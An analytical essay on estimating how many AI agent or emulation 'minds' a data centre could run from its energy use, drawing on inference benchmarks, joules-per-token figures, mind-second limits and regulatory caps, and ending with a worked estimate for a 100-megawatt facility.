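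Even these figures are probably optimistic. Eight-bit numbers may not be precise enough to simulate neurons, and the bottlenecks that Zanichelli and colleagues identified, in memory capacity and chip-to-chip links, would keep the chips well below their peak performance. Until someone builds a working emulation, we can infer little from an energy reading about how many emulations a facility could run.

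### Why text generation depends on memory

For language models, engineers know the number of operations much more precisely, but it is still a poor guide to energy. Epoch AI estimates inference time by calculating how long the chips need to do the arithmetic and to move the data, then taking the longer time. Processing a prompt is mostly arithmetic, while generating text is mostly data movement because each new token requires another pass through the weights.

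Epoch AI's example is Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 GB200 accelerators. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so reading the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. The rack also has to read each session's KV cache, which is about 0.28 gigabytes for a prompt of 8,000 tokens and a reply of 1,000.

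In the model, the rack starts reading the next prompts while it writes the current replies. Its throughput then follows a simple formula. For B sessions, each writing 1,000 tokens, a full cycle takes 869 + 0.5B milliseconds while data movement sets the pace, and 1.5B milliseconds once arithmetic does. The change comes at about 869 sessions. To show the effect on energy, the last column assumes that the rack always draws 100 kilowatts:

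| Sessions in the batch | Tokens per second, each session | Tokens per second, whole rack | Joules per token at 100 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 | 87 |
| 10 | 1,140 | 11,400 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 | 0.92 |
| 869 | 770 | 667,000 | 0.15 |
| 2,000 | 330 | 667,000 | 0.15 |

The arithmetic per token is the same in every row, yet the energy per token falls by a factor of almost 600. The first hundred sessions use almost no extra energy because the rack has to read the weights anyway. Beyond 869 sessions, a larger batch only makes each session slower. An operator that wants cheap tokens will therefore fill its batches, but the speed users expect limits how large the batches can be. Epoch AI assumes users expect at least 35 tokens a second.

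Real racks don't reach these speeds. When Epoch AI compared its model with 111 benchmark runs of the related Kimi K2.5, the model fit best if it assumed that chips achieved 65% of their peak arithmetic rate and 30% of their memory bandwidth, with an extra delay of 5 milliseconds per step. A real rack would also draw less power with one session than with several hundred, so the true range of joules per token is narrower than in the table.

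Counting operations can give a misleading estimate of token output. According to Epoch AI's specifications, a rack of GB300s has 50% more 4-bit FLOP/s than a rack of GB200s but the same memory bandwidth. With small batches, the two racks would generate tokens at about the same speed, although an inspector going by operations would expect 50% more tokens from the GB300s.

Some techniques use extra arithmetic to save time. Kimi K2.6 stores its KV cache in compressed form, which roughly quadruples the arithmetic for attention but greatly reduces the data the chips have to move. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the writing speed at a given batch size and raises total throughput, including reading, by 1.6 to 2 times. Speculative decoding also makes it harder to infer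 the number of sessions from the number of passes, since one session may produce several tokens per pass.

Prompt length also matters. With prompts of 25,000 tokens instead of 8,000, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 130 sessions instead of 869. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could write 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. The first figure is 40 times the last for the same chips running the same model. These estimates assume that the chips process each prompt in full, but coding agents can reuse most of their prompt from the KV cache, so prompt length would probably affect them less.

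That cache shares the chips' memory with the model's weights. Quilici and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200 and B300 chips. The B300 has 50% more memory, but the B300 system could hold nearly twice as much working state, about 43 million tokens against 22 million. This is because the weights take up the same space on both, so nearly all the extra memory can go to sessions. With 384 agents, the B300 system got 91% of the input it needed from the chips' own memory. The B200 system got only 73% that way with 196 agents, and had to fetch much of the rest from slower memory outside the accelerators.

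Large mixture-of-experts models also depend on the links between chips. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and R&D World's *China’s Kimi K3 comes close to Fable benchmarks* estimates that its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each. Eight B200s together have 1.44 terabytes of memory, which leaves almost no room for sessions. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 accelerators with fast connections, because the experts sit on different chips and constantly exchange data. Zhao and Liu expect these links to become the next bottleneck after memory.

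### AgentPerf and the energy per token

Since so much depends on the batch, the memory and the software, an inspector would do better to start from a measurement. AgentPerf, an Artificial Analysis benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions, comes close to what an inspector needs. According to *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the sessions come from agents fixing problems in public code and run for up to 200 turns. The test doubles the number of simultaneous agents until the system becomes too slow, then searches for the highest number the system can sustain.

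A system passes if at least three quarters of requests receive tokens at the target speed and 95% receive their first token within a time limit. Artificial Analysis divides the number of agents by the megawatts that the accelerators and their memory draw during the test, excluding power for ordinary processors, networking and cooling.

NVIDIA reports results from the benchmark's launch in June 2026 for two of its own systems running DeepSeek V4 Pro at a target of 30 tokens a second. The last three rows below follow from the first two:

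| | GB300 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 |
| Concurrent agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 |
| Power per chip | about 940 W | about 540 W |
| Output tokens per second per megawatt | 1.84 million | 78,000 |
| Joules per output token | 0.54 | 12.8 |

A megawatt is a million joules per second. If it powers 61,400 agents that each write 30 tokens a second, they produce 1.84 million tokens a second, so each token takes about 0.54 joules. The same calculation gives 12.8 joules per token on the H200. These figures include the energy spent reading prompts and tool results, because the benchmark measures all the power the chips draw while the agents work.

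The calculation assumes that every agent writes at exactly 30 tokens a second without pausing, but agents have to wait for their tools and for the first token of each reply. If a reply takes three seconds to start and ten seconds to write, and the agent then waits one second for a tool, it writes for 10 of every 14 seconds. The figure for the GB300 would then rise to 0.76 joules per token. However, three quarters of requests must reach at least 30 tokens a second, so the average speed may well be higher. If agents averaged 45 tokens a second while writing, the figure would fall back to about 0.51.

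The benchmark leaves out the energy that tools use. NVIDIA explains that AgentPerf simulates the time a tool takes without running the tool. A real coding agent would run its test programs on ordinary processors, and the facility's meter would include that energy.

The comparison between chips is less certain than the figure for either chip. NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200 system and warned that its configuration may have more room for improvement. Tuning could therefore account for some of the 24-fold difference in agents per megawatt. An operator with well-tuned H200s might need far less than 12.8 joules per token, in which case an inspector using that figure would underestimate how much the operator's minds could think.

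NVIDIA lists speed targets of 30, 100 and 300 tokens a second, but Artificial Analysis' launch announcement lists 20, 60 and 180. At 20 tokens a second, Forkast reports 91,507 agents per megawatt on the GB300, which works out to nearly the same energy per token. Artificial Analysis has since replaced agents per megawatt as its main result with total throughput per megawatt, which counts input as well as output tokens. Dividing a megawatt by the newer figure would greatly understate the energy used per output token.

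The GB300 result can also test the calculation by operations. Each chip generated 57.5 × 30 = 1,725 tokens a second. At 98 billion FLOP per token, that is 169 trillion FLOP/s, or 1.1% of the chip's 4-bit peak of 15,000 trillion. The chip also did other arithmetic, such as processing tool results, and some of its work used 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is lower. Even so, an inspector who assumed 30% utilization would have estimated about 27 times as many tokens as the system generated.

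Using the achieved model FLOPs utilization (MFU) would correct the error, but calculating MFU requires the token count, which is enough to calculate mind-seconds without estimating operations.

### How much the workload changes the answer

AgentX, a rival benchmark that SemiAnalysis launched in August 2026, uses much longer sessions. According to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, it has 393 sessions recorded from people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request has 142,016 tokens of input and 444 of output, whereas AgentPerf's requests average about 27,000 tokens of input, so a chip can probably hold fewer AgentX sessions than AgentPerf sessions.

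To protect privacy, SemiAnalysis replaced the text with artificial tokens but kept the length of each request, the pauses and the parts that successive requests share. The recordings also preserve how the work is structured, such as when an agent starts several subagents and waits for them to finish before continuing. A faster system therefore receives the next requests earlier and finishes a session sooner, as it would in real use.

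The two benchmarks may also count different things. AgentX counts an agent and all its subagents as one unit. About 44% of these units contain subagents, with up to ten active at a time, so a test with 50 agents could in principle also run 500 subagents, for a total of 550 sessions. If a law counted each session as a mind, the legal population could be up to eleven times the benchmark's figure.

AgentX is easier for inspectors to check because its methods are open. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* lists joules per token among the published measures, and each result links to the settings and power readings behind it. Anyone with the same hardware can repeat a test. AgentPerf keeps its main set of sessions private so that vendors can't tune their systems to it, but this makes the benchmark harder for outsiders to check.

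Software can change these results quickly. Quilici and colleagues describe a scheduling change in SGLang, a widely used serving program, that stopped long prompts from delaying sessions that were already generating output. It raised output on DeepSeek V4 Pro by 141%, though the median wait for a first token grew from 36.5 to 59 seconds. If the chips' power draw stayed the same, the energy per output token fell by more than half, and an inspector using the earlier figure would have missed more than half of the tokens.

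A third benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, gives a very different figure for the GB300. NVIDIA (2026) reports results from November 2026 for Kimi K3, with each user receiving at least 50 tokens a second on average. A system of 48 GB300s generated 2,210 tokens a second on 60 kilowatts, or 27 joules per token. A system of 32 chips from NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin line generated 41,414 tokens a second on about 101 kilowatts, or 2.4 joules per token. The Vera Rubin result is provisional until MLCommons, which runs the benchmark, verifies it.

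The page doesn't state whether these totals include input tokens, but they probably don't. On the Vera Rubin system, 1,024 simultaneous requests, each averaging 50.4 tokens a second, would produce about 51,600 tokens a second if none paused. The reported total is 80% of that. If it included the long inputs that agents send, it would almost certainly be much higher.

The GB300 figure is 27 joules per token in the Kimi K3 test and 0.54 in AgentPerf, a 50-fold difference. Kimi K3 is a larger model, and its figure is based on the power available to the system, while AgentPerf's is based on the power the chips drew. But the main reason is probably batching. The GB300 system handled just one request per chip in the Kimi test, compared with 57.5 agents per chip in AgentPerf, so each read of the weights served far fewer sessions. An inspector who knows only that a hall contains GB300s therefore can't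 tell which figure to use.

### The Inference Performance Index

Benchmarks cover only a few combinations of chip and model. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, published on 9 November 2026, estimates performance across many types of chip. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) rates hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s.

The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* explains that the index estimates how many agent requests a chip could serve at once if each had 262,000 tokens already in its cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. By this measure, one GB300 equals eight H200s, a much larger advantage than it has in peak 8-bit arithmetic.

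In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines the index with chip sales and finds that inference capacity grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The Russian report dates the comparison from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026 and gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in inference capacity. At the end of that period, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and GB300, made up half of the world's peak computing capacity but about 73% of its capacity for running agents.

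The difference would matter to a regulator that set its limits in H100-equivalents, which measure 8-bit arithmetic. Over that year, the number of agents that each H100-equivalent could serve rose by about 77% on average. A cap on H100-equivalents would have allowed the population to grow by that much.

The index describes what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, the GB300's actual throughput was about half the predicted figure. An inspector should therefore treat the index as a rough upper estimate of capacity and expect the gap to narrow as software improves.

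The index's ratios between chips also differ from the benchmark results. In AgentPerf, a GB300 could serve 41 times as many agents as an H200, compared with eight times in the index. The index predicts a gain of about 2.2 times per chip from the GB300 to Vera Rubin, while NVIDIA's Kimi K3 results imply about 28 times. Differences in tuning probably explain part of the gap. The speed targets also matter, because an older chip that can barely reach the required speed has to run very small batches, which makes the newer chip look much better.

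### From tokens to mind-seconds

The last step multiplies joules per token by tokens per subjective second. These are the results for the two conventions of 8.3 and 28 tokens:

| System and model | Date of result | Power counted | Joules per token | Joules per mind-second at 8.3 tokens | At 28 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200, DeepSeek V4 Pro | June 2026 | Accelerators, measured | 12.8 | 106 | 359 |
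| GB300, DeepSeek V4 Pro | June 2026 | Accelerators, measured | 0.54 | 4.5 | 15 |
| GB300, Kimi K3 | November 2026 | System, provisioned | 27 | 225 | 760 |
| Vera Rubin, Kimi K3 | November 2026, provisional | System, provisioned | 2.4 | 20 | 68 |

At 278 tokens per subjective second, each figure in the last column would be about ten times as large. The 28 and 278 come from GPT-5, an August 2025 model, so they may not suit DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3. A regulator would also have to revise a model's figure whenever a new version's reasoning was longer or shorter.

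The two DeepSeek figures apply to energy delivered to the accelerators. The Kimi figures are based on the power provisioned for a whole system, so an inspector who applied them to accelerator energy would underestimate the mind-seconds.

An inspector with access to the site could measure joules per token directly instead of using a figure from someone else's benchmark. The operator could run a known set of sessions on its own racks while the inspector recorded the power and counted the tokens. The result would reflect the operator's own chips, model and software. However, the operator would have a reason to run the test inefficiently, because a higher figure for joules per token would make the same electricity use imply fewer minds. The inspector could guard against this by checking that the batch sizes and serving settings matched the facility's normal records, and by repeating the test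 after each major software update.

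## Why energy limits mind-seconds and not the number of instances

An inspector who knows how many joules a mind-second takes can calculate an upper limit on total subjective time from an electricity meter reading. The reading doesn't limit the number of minds, because an operator can use the same electricity to run a few minds quickly or many slowly.

### The limit on subjective time

Suppose that instance i runs at speed s_i for t_i clock seconds. It lives through s_i × t_i subjective seconds. If each of those costs at least e joules, the instance uses at least e × s_i × t_i joules. All the instances together cannot use more than the available energy E, so adding them up and dividing by e gives

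sum of (s_i × t_i) ≤ E ÷ e

At any moment, the same reasoning applies to the power P:

sum of s_i ≤ P ÷ e

The sum of the run speeds equals the number of instances, N, multiplied by their average run speed:

N × average run speed ≤ P ÷ e

The number of instances, N, appears in the inequality only multiplied by the average speed. Halving the average speed therefore doubles the number of instances that the power allows, and any N satisfies the inequality if the average speed is low enough.

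One megawatt-hour is 3.6 billion joules. At 100 joules per mind-second, close to the figure for an H200 at 8.3 tokens per subjective second, it pays for at most 36 million mind-seconds, or 10,000 mind-hours. An operator could use them up within one hour in very different ways:

| Instances | Run speed | Subjective time each lives through in the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 hours |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 hour |
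| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 36 seconds |

The operator could also spread the energy over a longer period and run a single mind at the reference pace for almost 14 months.

If the inspector forgets to subtract the energy used for cooling or training from E, the limit is higher than necessary but still true. Overestimating e, however, makes the limit false. If a mind-second uses 50 joules and the inspector assumes 100, a site that produced 20,000 mind-hours from a megawatt-hour would appear incapable of producing more than 10,000.

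### Agents per megawatt at two speeds

The AgentPerf results for the GB300 provide a rough test. The figure at 20 tokens a second comes from Callahan (2026), in *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark*, and the one at 30 from NVIDIA:

| Target speed (tokens per second) | Run speed at 8.3 tokens per subjective second | Agents per megawatt | Mind-seconds per second per megawatt |
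|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 | 91,507 | 220,500 |
| 30 | 3.6 | 61,400 | 221,900 |

The number of agents differs by 49%, while the number of mind-seconds differs by less than 1%.

The two results may not come from the same configuration. Artificial Analysis said at the launch that settings for this model were improving almost daily, so the figures could come from different software versions. An operator may also use one setup for many slow agents and another for fewer fast ones. Under the inequality, we would expect this close match from a chip running near its best efficiency at both speeds, but two points from different publications can't confirm that explanation.

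The H200's total output per megawatt seems to fall as each agent runs faster. At 20 tokens a second per agent, Callahan puts the GB300's lead over the H200 at roughly 20 times, which implies about 4,600 H200 agents per megawatt, or 92,000 tokens a second in total. At 30 tokens a second, NVIDIA's figure of 2,600 agents gives a total of 78,000, about 15% less. The estimate at the slower speed depends on the rounded "20 times", so the size of the drop is uncertain.

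Making each session faster should eventually lower total output on any chip, because the operator has to run smaller batches. In Epoch AI's model of a rack running Kimi K2.6, cutting the batch from 869 sessions to 100 makes each session only about 40% faster and reduces total output by five sixths. Even a session with the whole rack to itself can't exceed 1,150 tokens a second, or a run speed of about 139, so there is a limit to how much speed an operator can gain by running fewer sessions.

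If the GB300's total throughput held steady at higher speeds, a megawatt would serve about 30,700 agents at 60 tokens a second and 10,200 at 180, but the real numbers are probably lower. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims that its newer Vera Rubin system delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a companion NVIDIA post gives the speed for that claim as 160 tokens a second per user. The claimed gain is far larger than the 2.2 times per chip that Epoch AI's index predicts, probably in large part because the GB300's throughput has already dropped at that speed. NVIDIA made the measurements itself, on the AgentX workload, and SemiAnalysis had yet to review them.

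AgentPerf's lead metric in June 2026 was agents per megawatt, which means little without the speed at which the agents write. By November, Artificial Analysis was publishing a curve for each system that plots total throughput against the speed of each request. The curve is more useful for estimating subjective time because it shows how much total throughput an operator gives up to serve each request faster.

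### How low the energy per mind-second can go

The limit holds only if e is the least energy that a mind-second could require, and energy use varies with how the operator runs the hardware. An inspector who measures 500 joules per mind-second on a half-empty rack can't use 500 as e, because the operator could later fill the batches and use less energy per mind-second. The right value of e is the lowest that anyone could achieve on the installed chips at any speed.

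A small model needs far less energy per token than a large one, so e has to be based on the least energy-intensive model that still counts as a mind under the law. If the law counted small models as minds, an operator could switch to one and produce many more mind-seconds from the same energy supply.

Running a chip faster also takes more energy per operation, because its circuits need a higher voltage to switch faster, and the energy used in each switch is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage. In an idealised chip whose voltage rises in proportion to its clock speed, halving the clock speed cuts the energy per operation to a quarter and the power to an eighth. Eight chips at half speed would draw as much power as one at full speed and do four times the work.

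Real chips don't allow savings on that scale. Their circuits fail below a certain voltage, and they leak current whenever they are on, so running a chip very slowly wastes more energy per operation. Energy per operation is lowest at some intermediate speed, and an inspector should use the value at that speed. The gains can still be considerable. NVIDIA says its power-management technology lets a site provision up to 40% more GPUs within the same power budget, which raises throughput per megawatt. A limit calculated from chips at their usual settings would miss that gain.

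Physics sets a much lower minimum for ordinary computing. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. If a mind needs 10^15 operations per subjective second, Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the brain, and each operation erases 100 bits, a mind-second would use at least 0.0003 joules, compared with 350 joules on H100s working at their peak rate. At that minimum, a megawatt-hour could power about 3.5 billion mind-hours. An inspector can't use this minimum to estimate a population, because it would allow any existing data centre far more minds than its hardware could run.

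Reversible computing could remove even that minimum, because Landauer's principle sets no lower limit on the energy of a step that erases no information. A reversible computer would lose less energy per step if it ran more slowly. In a simple model, the energy lost per mind-second is proportional to run speed, so halving the speed of every mind would let the same power supply run four times as many minds and produce twice as many mind-seconds in the same time. Energy would then no longer put a fixed limit on subjective time, since an operator could produce more of it by running more minds more slowly, until other losses took over. Present AI data centres don't use such hardware. If one did, an inspector would need to know the speed of the minds before choosing e.

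### Holding power and saved instances

A paused instance still needs somewhere to keep its state. Holding power is the power needed to keep that state in memory while the instance does no thinking, and it adds a term to the inequality. If each instance needs at least h watts of holding power,

(N × h) + (e × sum of s_i) ≤ P

The second term can't be negative, so N can't exceed P ÷ h. This limits the number of instances, but only loosely.

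A test of AgentX, the benchmark with longer coding sessions, gives a rough value for h. Quilici and colleagues ran 384 agents on eight B300s, or 48 per chip. If a B300 drew 170 watts when nearly idle, as AMD's MI300X does, h would be about 3.5 watts per agent, and a megawatt could hold the state of about 280,000 agents. The GB300 result at 30 tokens a second was 61,400 working agents per megawatt. An operator could therefore keep several times as many agents in memory as it could run at that speed on the same power, and more if their sessions were shorter.

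Holding a session and processing it place separate demands on the hardware. More than 85% of the agent tokens on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, come from cached prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. These tokens take far less computation than text the model has to process from scratch, but the chips still have to keep the results of earlier processing in memory.

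Operators can reduce h by moving state out of the accelerators. Serving software can copy the KV cache from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory in the same package as the processor, to the server's ordinary memory or solid-state drives, and bring it back when the session resumes. Quilici and colleagues explain that the copy in ordinary memory usually duplicates everything in HBM, so an inspector who added up the sessions in both kinds of memory would count many of them twice.

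A saved instance needs no power while it is stored on an unplugged drive. By Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, a session of 100,000 tokens takes up about 3.1 gigabytes, so a 30-terabyte drive could hold nearly 10,000 such sessions. If the operator kept only the text, at about four bytes per token, the same drive could hold about 75 million, and a server could rebuild each session's cache when needed. If the counting rule includes transcripts as stored instances, one unplugged drive could hold more instances than any data centre runs.

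An emulation would be harder to compress because its state includes the strengths of its connections, but the drive storing it would still need no power between uses.

An operator can also rotate saved instances through working memory. Suppose a system has room for 1,000 sessions and the operator has 100,000. If each spends 1% of the time in memory and writes at the reference pace while there, its average run speed is 0.01. All 100,000 make progress every day, but at most 1,000 run at any moment, so a count of running sessions would miss at least 99% of them. Quilici and colleagues found that heavy reliance on ordinary memory caused unreasonable delays on H200s, but delay matters only if someone is waiting for an answer or the law requires a minimum speed.

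### Memory and the number of resident agents

Memory capacity limits how many instances can be resident, that is, held on the accelerators and ready to run. The approximate limit is

resident sessions ≤ (accelerator memory − weights) ÷ working state per session

Zhao and Liu calculate the memory that each request needs, including its share of the weights. For Llama 3 70B, an older type of model that uses all its weights for every token, they find that in most agent workloads a single request can need more memory than a B200 has.

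Two chips with the same listed power can hold very different numbers of sessions. The H100 and H200 are both 700-watt chips, but the H200 has 76% more memory, according to Epoch AI. Loading 70 gigabytes of weights leaves about 10 gigabytes free on an H100 and 71 on an H200, so the H200 could hold seven times as many sessions. An inspector couldn't detect this difference from the wattage alone.

Session length matters just as much. In the AgentX runs on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input, so the B300 system's cache of 43 million tokens could hold about 490 sessions of that length. One request in ten had more than 272,000 tokens, and the cache could hold only about 160 sessions of 272,000 tokens each. These figures are for sessions that share none of the cache. Agents that start from the same instructions can share part of it, so more might fit.

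By these figures, the million slow minds in the earlier example would all fit in memory on real hardware only if their sessions were short. At 940 watts each, a megawatt runs about 1,060 accelerators. If each holds as much cache as a B300 in the test, there is room for about 5.7 billion tokens, or 5,700 for each of a million sessions. That is enough for a short conversation, but coding agents would have to take turns. Some newer designs would ease the limit. In Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model, some layers store state whose size in theory stays constant as the session grows.

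The largest published estimate of this kind starts from the supply of memory. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarise an Epoch AI report published on 2 October 2026. AI hardware production depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the report uses projected HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many GB300-equivalent chips manufacturers could make. It then multiplies the number of chips by the number of agents each could run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of the kind of model behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

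Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates 33 million to 171 million concurrent agents running frontier models. Its inputs include memory supply, serving benchmarks and the cost of an agent-hour. It presumably uses cost data because the companies behind frontier models don't publish how many sessions each chip can serve. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which outsiders can benchmark, Li and Bye report about 1.9 billion agents on the same hardware.

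If the estimate of 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents used NVIDIA's figure of 57.5 agents per chip, it would correspond to about 33 million GB300-equivalents. With that many chips, the frontier estimate would imply only one to five agents per chip. On the same assumption, the accelerators running all the DeepSeek agents would draw about 31 gigawatts, excluding cooling and the rest of the servers.

These figures describe potential capacity. The calculation assigns all the chips to agents, but when Li and Bye estimate revenue, they assume that 20% of computing serves paying customers. At that share, the frontier range would fall to 7–34 million. They also warn that construction delays could hold back some of the hardware.

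Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls the figure of nearly 2 billion an upper bound that assumes cheap models, but it is an upper bound only for agents working at a commercially useful speed. The method starts with memory but converts chips to agents using benchmarks that require a minimum writing speed, so it doesn't calculate how many sessions the memory could hold. If operators accepted slower agents, the same chips could serve more of them.

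Li and Bye convert agents into workers by counting hours. An agent that never stops is active for 168 hours a week, compared with 40 for a full-time employee, so they treat the frontier range as equivalent to 140 million to 700 million employees. This comparison leaves out speed, although they note that agents can work much faster than people. Estimating mind-seconds would require the agents' run speed as well as their hours.

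AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing resources. Both the number of copies and their speed are needed to calculate the total, which is 50 million mind-seconds per second. The total also depends on the assumed pace of human thinking. The forecast equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, which implies a human pace of 600 words a minute. At Epoch AI's figure of 380 words a minute, the same output would amount to 79 million mind-seconds per second.

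### A legal minimum speed

A law could turn the energy limit into a limit on numbers by requiring every mind to run at or above some minimum speed. If s_min is that speed, N instances produce at least N × s_min mind-seconds per second, so

N ≤ P ÷ (e × s_min)

At 100 joules per mind-second, a megawatt could support at most 10,000 minds if each must run at no less than 1 mind-second per second, or 100,000 if the minimum is 0.1. Without a minimum, the formula sets no limit on the number of minds, because each could run arbitrarily slowly.

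There may be reasons to require a minimum speed apart from counting. At run speed 0.01, a mind would experience 14.4 minutes per calendar day. It could hardly talk with anyone living at the ordinary pace, and a contract or court deadline could expire before it finished reading the document. A minimum speed would also oblige anyone who created a mind to keep supplying it with energy. An operator with 10,000 minds would need at least a megawatt at all times, and the law would have to allow for power cuts, when pausing the minds might be the only way to preserve them.

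Pauses make the rule harder to write. If the minimum speed applied at every instant, no operator could pause an instance to move it to another machine. If it applied to the average over a day, an operator could run each mind at speed 24 for one hour and store it for the other 23. At 10,000 mind-seconds per second, about 417 minds could run at once, and 10,000 could take turns over the day. The formula would give the right number for the day, but an inspector checking the machines at noon would find most of those minds in storage.

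Daily energy readings also cannot rule out a large number of short-lived copies. At 100 joules per mind-second, a million instances that ran at the reference pace for one minute before the operator deleted them would use only 1.7 megawatt-hours. A site that used 24 megawatt-hours a day could run them within that total by doing less work at other times, so the formula would limit only the average number of minds over the day, to 10,000.

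Power readings also can't show whether the operator is obeying the minimum speed. A site running a million minds at a hundredth of the reference pace would draw the same power as one running 10,000 at full pace. The inspector could conclude only that the site has no more than 10,000 minds or is breaking the speed rule. To find out which, the inspector would need the emulation software's record of simulated time or the timestamps in a serving log.

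Such a rule would suit language-model agents poorly. A chat session does no computation while it waits for the user, so its average speed depends largely on how quickly the user types. If the user stopped replying, the operator would have to end the session or generate tokens nobody had asked for to keep it above the minimum. A regulator could exempt waiting sessions, but then their number would again be unlimited.

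Customers also set a minimum speed, since few would pay for an agent that wrote one word a minute. AgentPerf's counts of agents per megawatt are meaningful because its speed targets reflect the services people buy. Speed matters less for work without a deadline. Quilici and colleagues mention that an operator might accept slow responses for batch processing and very long-running agents to get the most from the hardware. In those cases, a facility could hold far more agents than an inspector would expect from its power draw.

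### Why energy gives no lower limit

A site can draw a lot of electricity without running any minds, because the same accelerators can train models, render films or forecast the weather, and idle machines draw power too. At 100 joules per mind-second, a site that used a megawatt-hour could have run anywhere from zero to 36 million mind-seconds.

Proof that the site used all its energy on one language model would rule out zero mind-seconds, but the lower limit would still be hard to find. The inspector would need to know the most energy a mind-second could use, and an inefficient operator can make that figure very high. In Epoch AI's model of a rack, serving one session instead of a full batch raises the energy per token almost 600-fold. An operator who wanted to appear to have fewer minds would not need to serve sessions one at a time, because it could keep the batches full and understate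 the number of sessions in its log.

The upper limit can also expose owners who falsely claim too many minds, which they would have a reason to do if each registered mind brought them a vote or a payment. Suppose an owner claims to run 50,000 minds at the reference pace and a mind-second takes at least 100 joules. Those minds would need at least 5 megawatts, so a meter reading of 1 megawatt would disprove the claim. The owner could reply that the minds run at a fifth of that pace, or that 40,000 of them are paused. Votes or payments should therefore depend on a declared run speed that an inspector can check.

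### Capping instances or capping mind-seconds

A regulator has to choose which quantity a quota limits. Suppose the quota allows either 10,000 instances or 10,000 mind-seconds per second, and each mind-second costs 100 joules:

| What the operator runs | Power for thinking | Cap of 10,000 instances | Cap of 10,000 mind-seconds per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 instances at run speed 100 | 1 MW | Within the cap | Within the cap |
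| 10,000 at run speed 1 | 1 MW | Within the cap | Within the cap |
| 10,000 at run speed 5 | 5 MW | Within the cap | Five times over |
| 1,000,000 at run speed 0.01 | 1 MW | 100 times over | Within the cap |
| 1,000,000 saved to disk | None | 100 times over, if stored copies count | Within the cap |

Under a cap on mind-seconds, the million slow minds could still outvote a city if each had a vote, even though each would live through only a few minutes a day. A voting law would therefore need a cap on instances, which a regulator couldn't enforce using electricity records. The regulator would need a register of minds and a way to find unregistered ones.

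A cap on instances gives operators an incentive to run each mind as fast as the hardware allows, because that gets more work from a fixed number of minds. The amount of subjective time could then rise several times over with no change in the official population. If the law is meant to limit suffering, and a longer subjective duration makes suffering worse, the 10,000 minds at run speed 5 could suffer five times as much as they would at the reference pace. A cap on mind-seconds would limit total subjective time at any run speed, and an inspector could at least partly check compliance from the power meter.

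If a regulator set the mind-second cap in megawatts, which are easy to meter, the permitted amount of subjective time would grow with every improvement in efficiency. At 100 joules per mind-second, a megawatt allows 10,000 mind-seconds per second, but at the GB300's 4.5 joules it allows about 222,000. To keep the cap fixed, the law would have to state it in mind-seconds and let the regulator recalculate the power limit as chips and software improved. Unless the regulator set a separate limit for each site, the power limit would be based on the efficiency of the best hardware on the market, and an operator with old chips would have to buy new ones or accept a smaller population.

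## A worked estimate for a 100-megawatt facility, compared with published counts

A data centre that draws a steady 100 MW could run about 3.6 million language-model agents on GB300 chips, or 150,000 on H200s, if each agent writes 30 tokens a second and the agents use all the accelerator power. On H100s, it could instead run about 33,000 minds that each need as much computation as a human brain. That last figure could be a hundred times too high or too low, because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs.

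### From 100 megawatts to 58

At a PUE of 1.2, about 83 of the 100 MW reach the IT equipment. If accelerators take 70% of that, they receive about 58 MW. Both the PUE and the 70% are assumptions, but the result agrees with Google's measurements of its Gemini service, in which working accelerators used 58% of the total energy. In the design figures for a 72-chip NVIDIA rack, accelerators use only 57% of the IT power, which would be 48 MW here.

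NVIDIA's figures for power losses also suggest that 58 MW is somewhat high. TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* reports that, according to NVIDIA, at most 70% of the electricity an AI data centre takes from the grid goes to AI processing. Cooling, power distribution and conversion take 20%, and another 10% is lost to badly configured racks, failures and restarts. The total loss can reach 40%. If the 60 to 70 MW left for AI processing also powers the ordinary processors, and 70% of it goes to accelerators, the accelerators get 42 to 49 MW.

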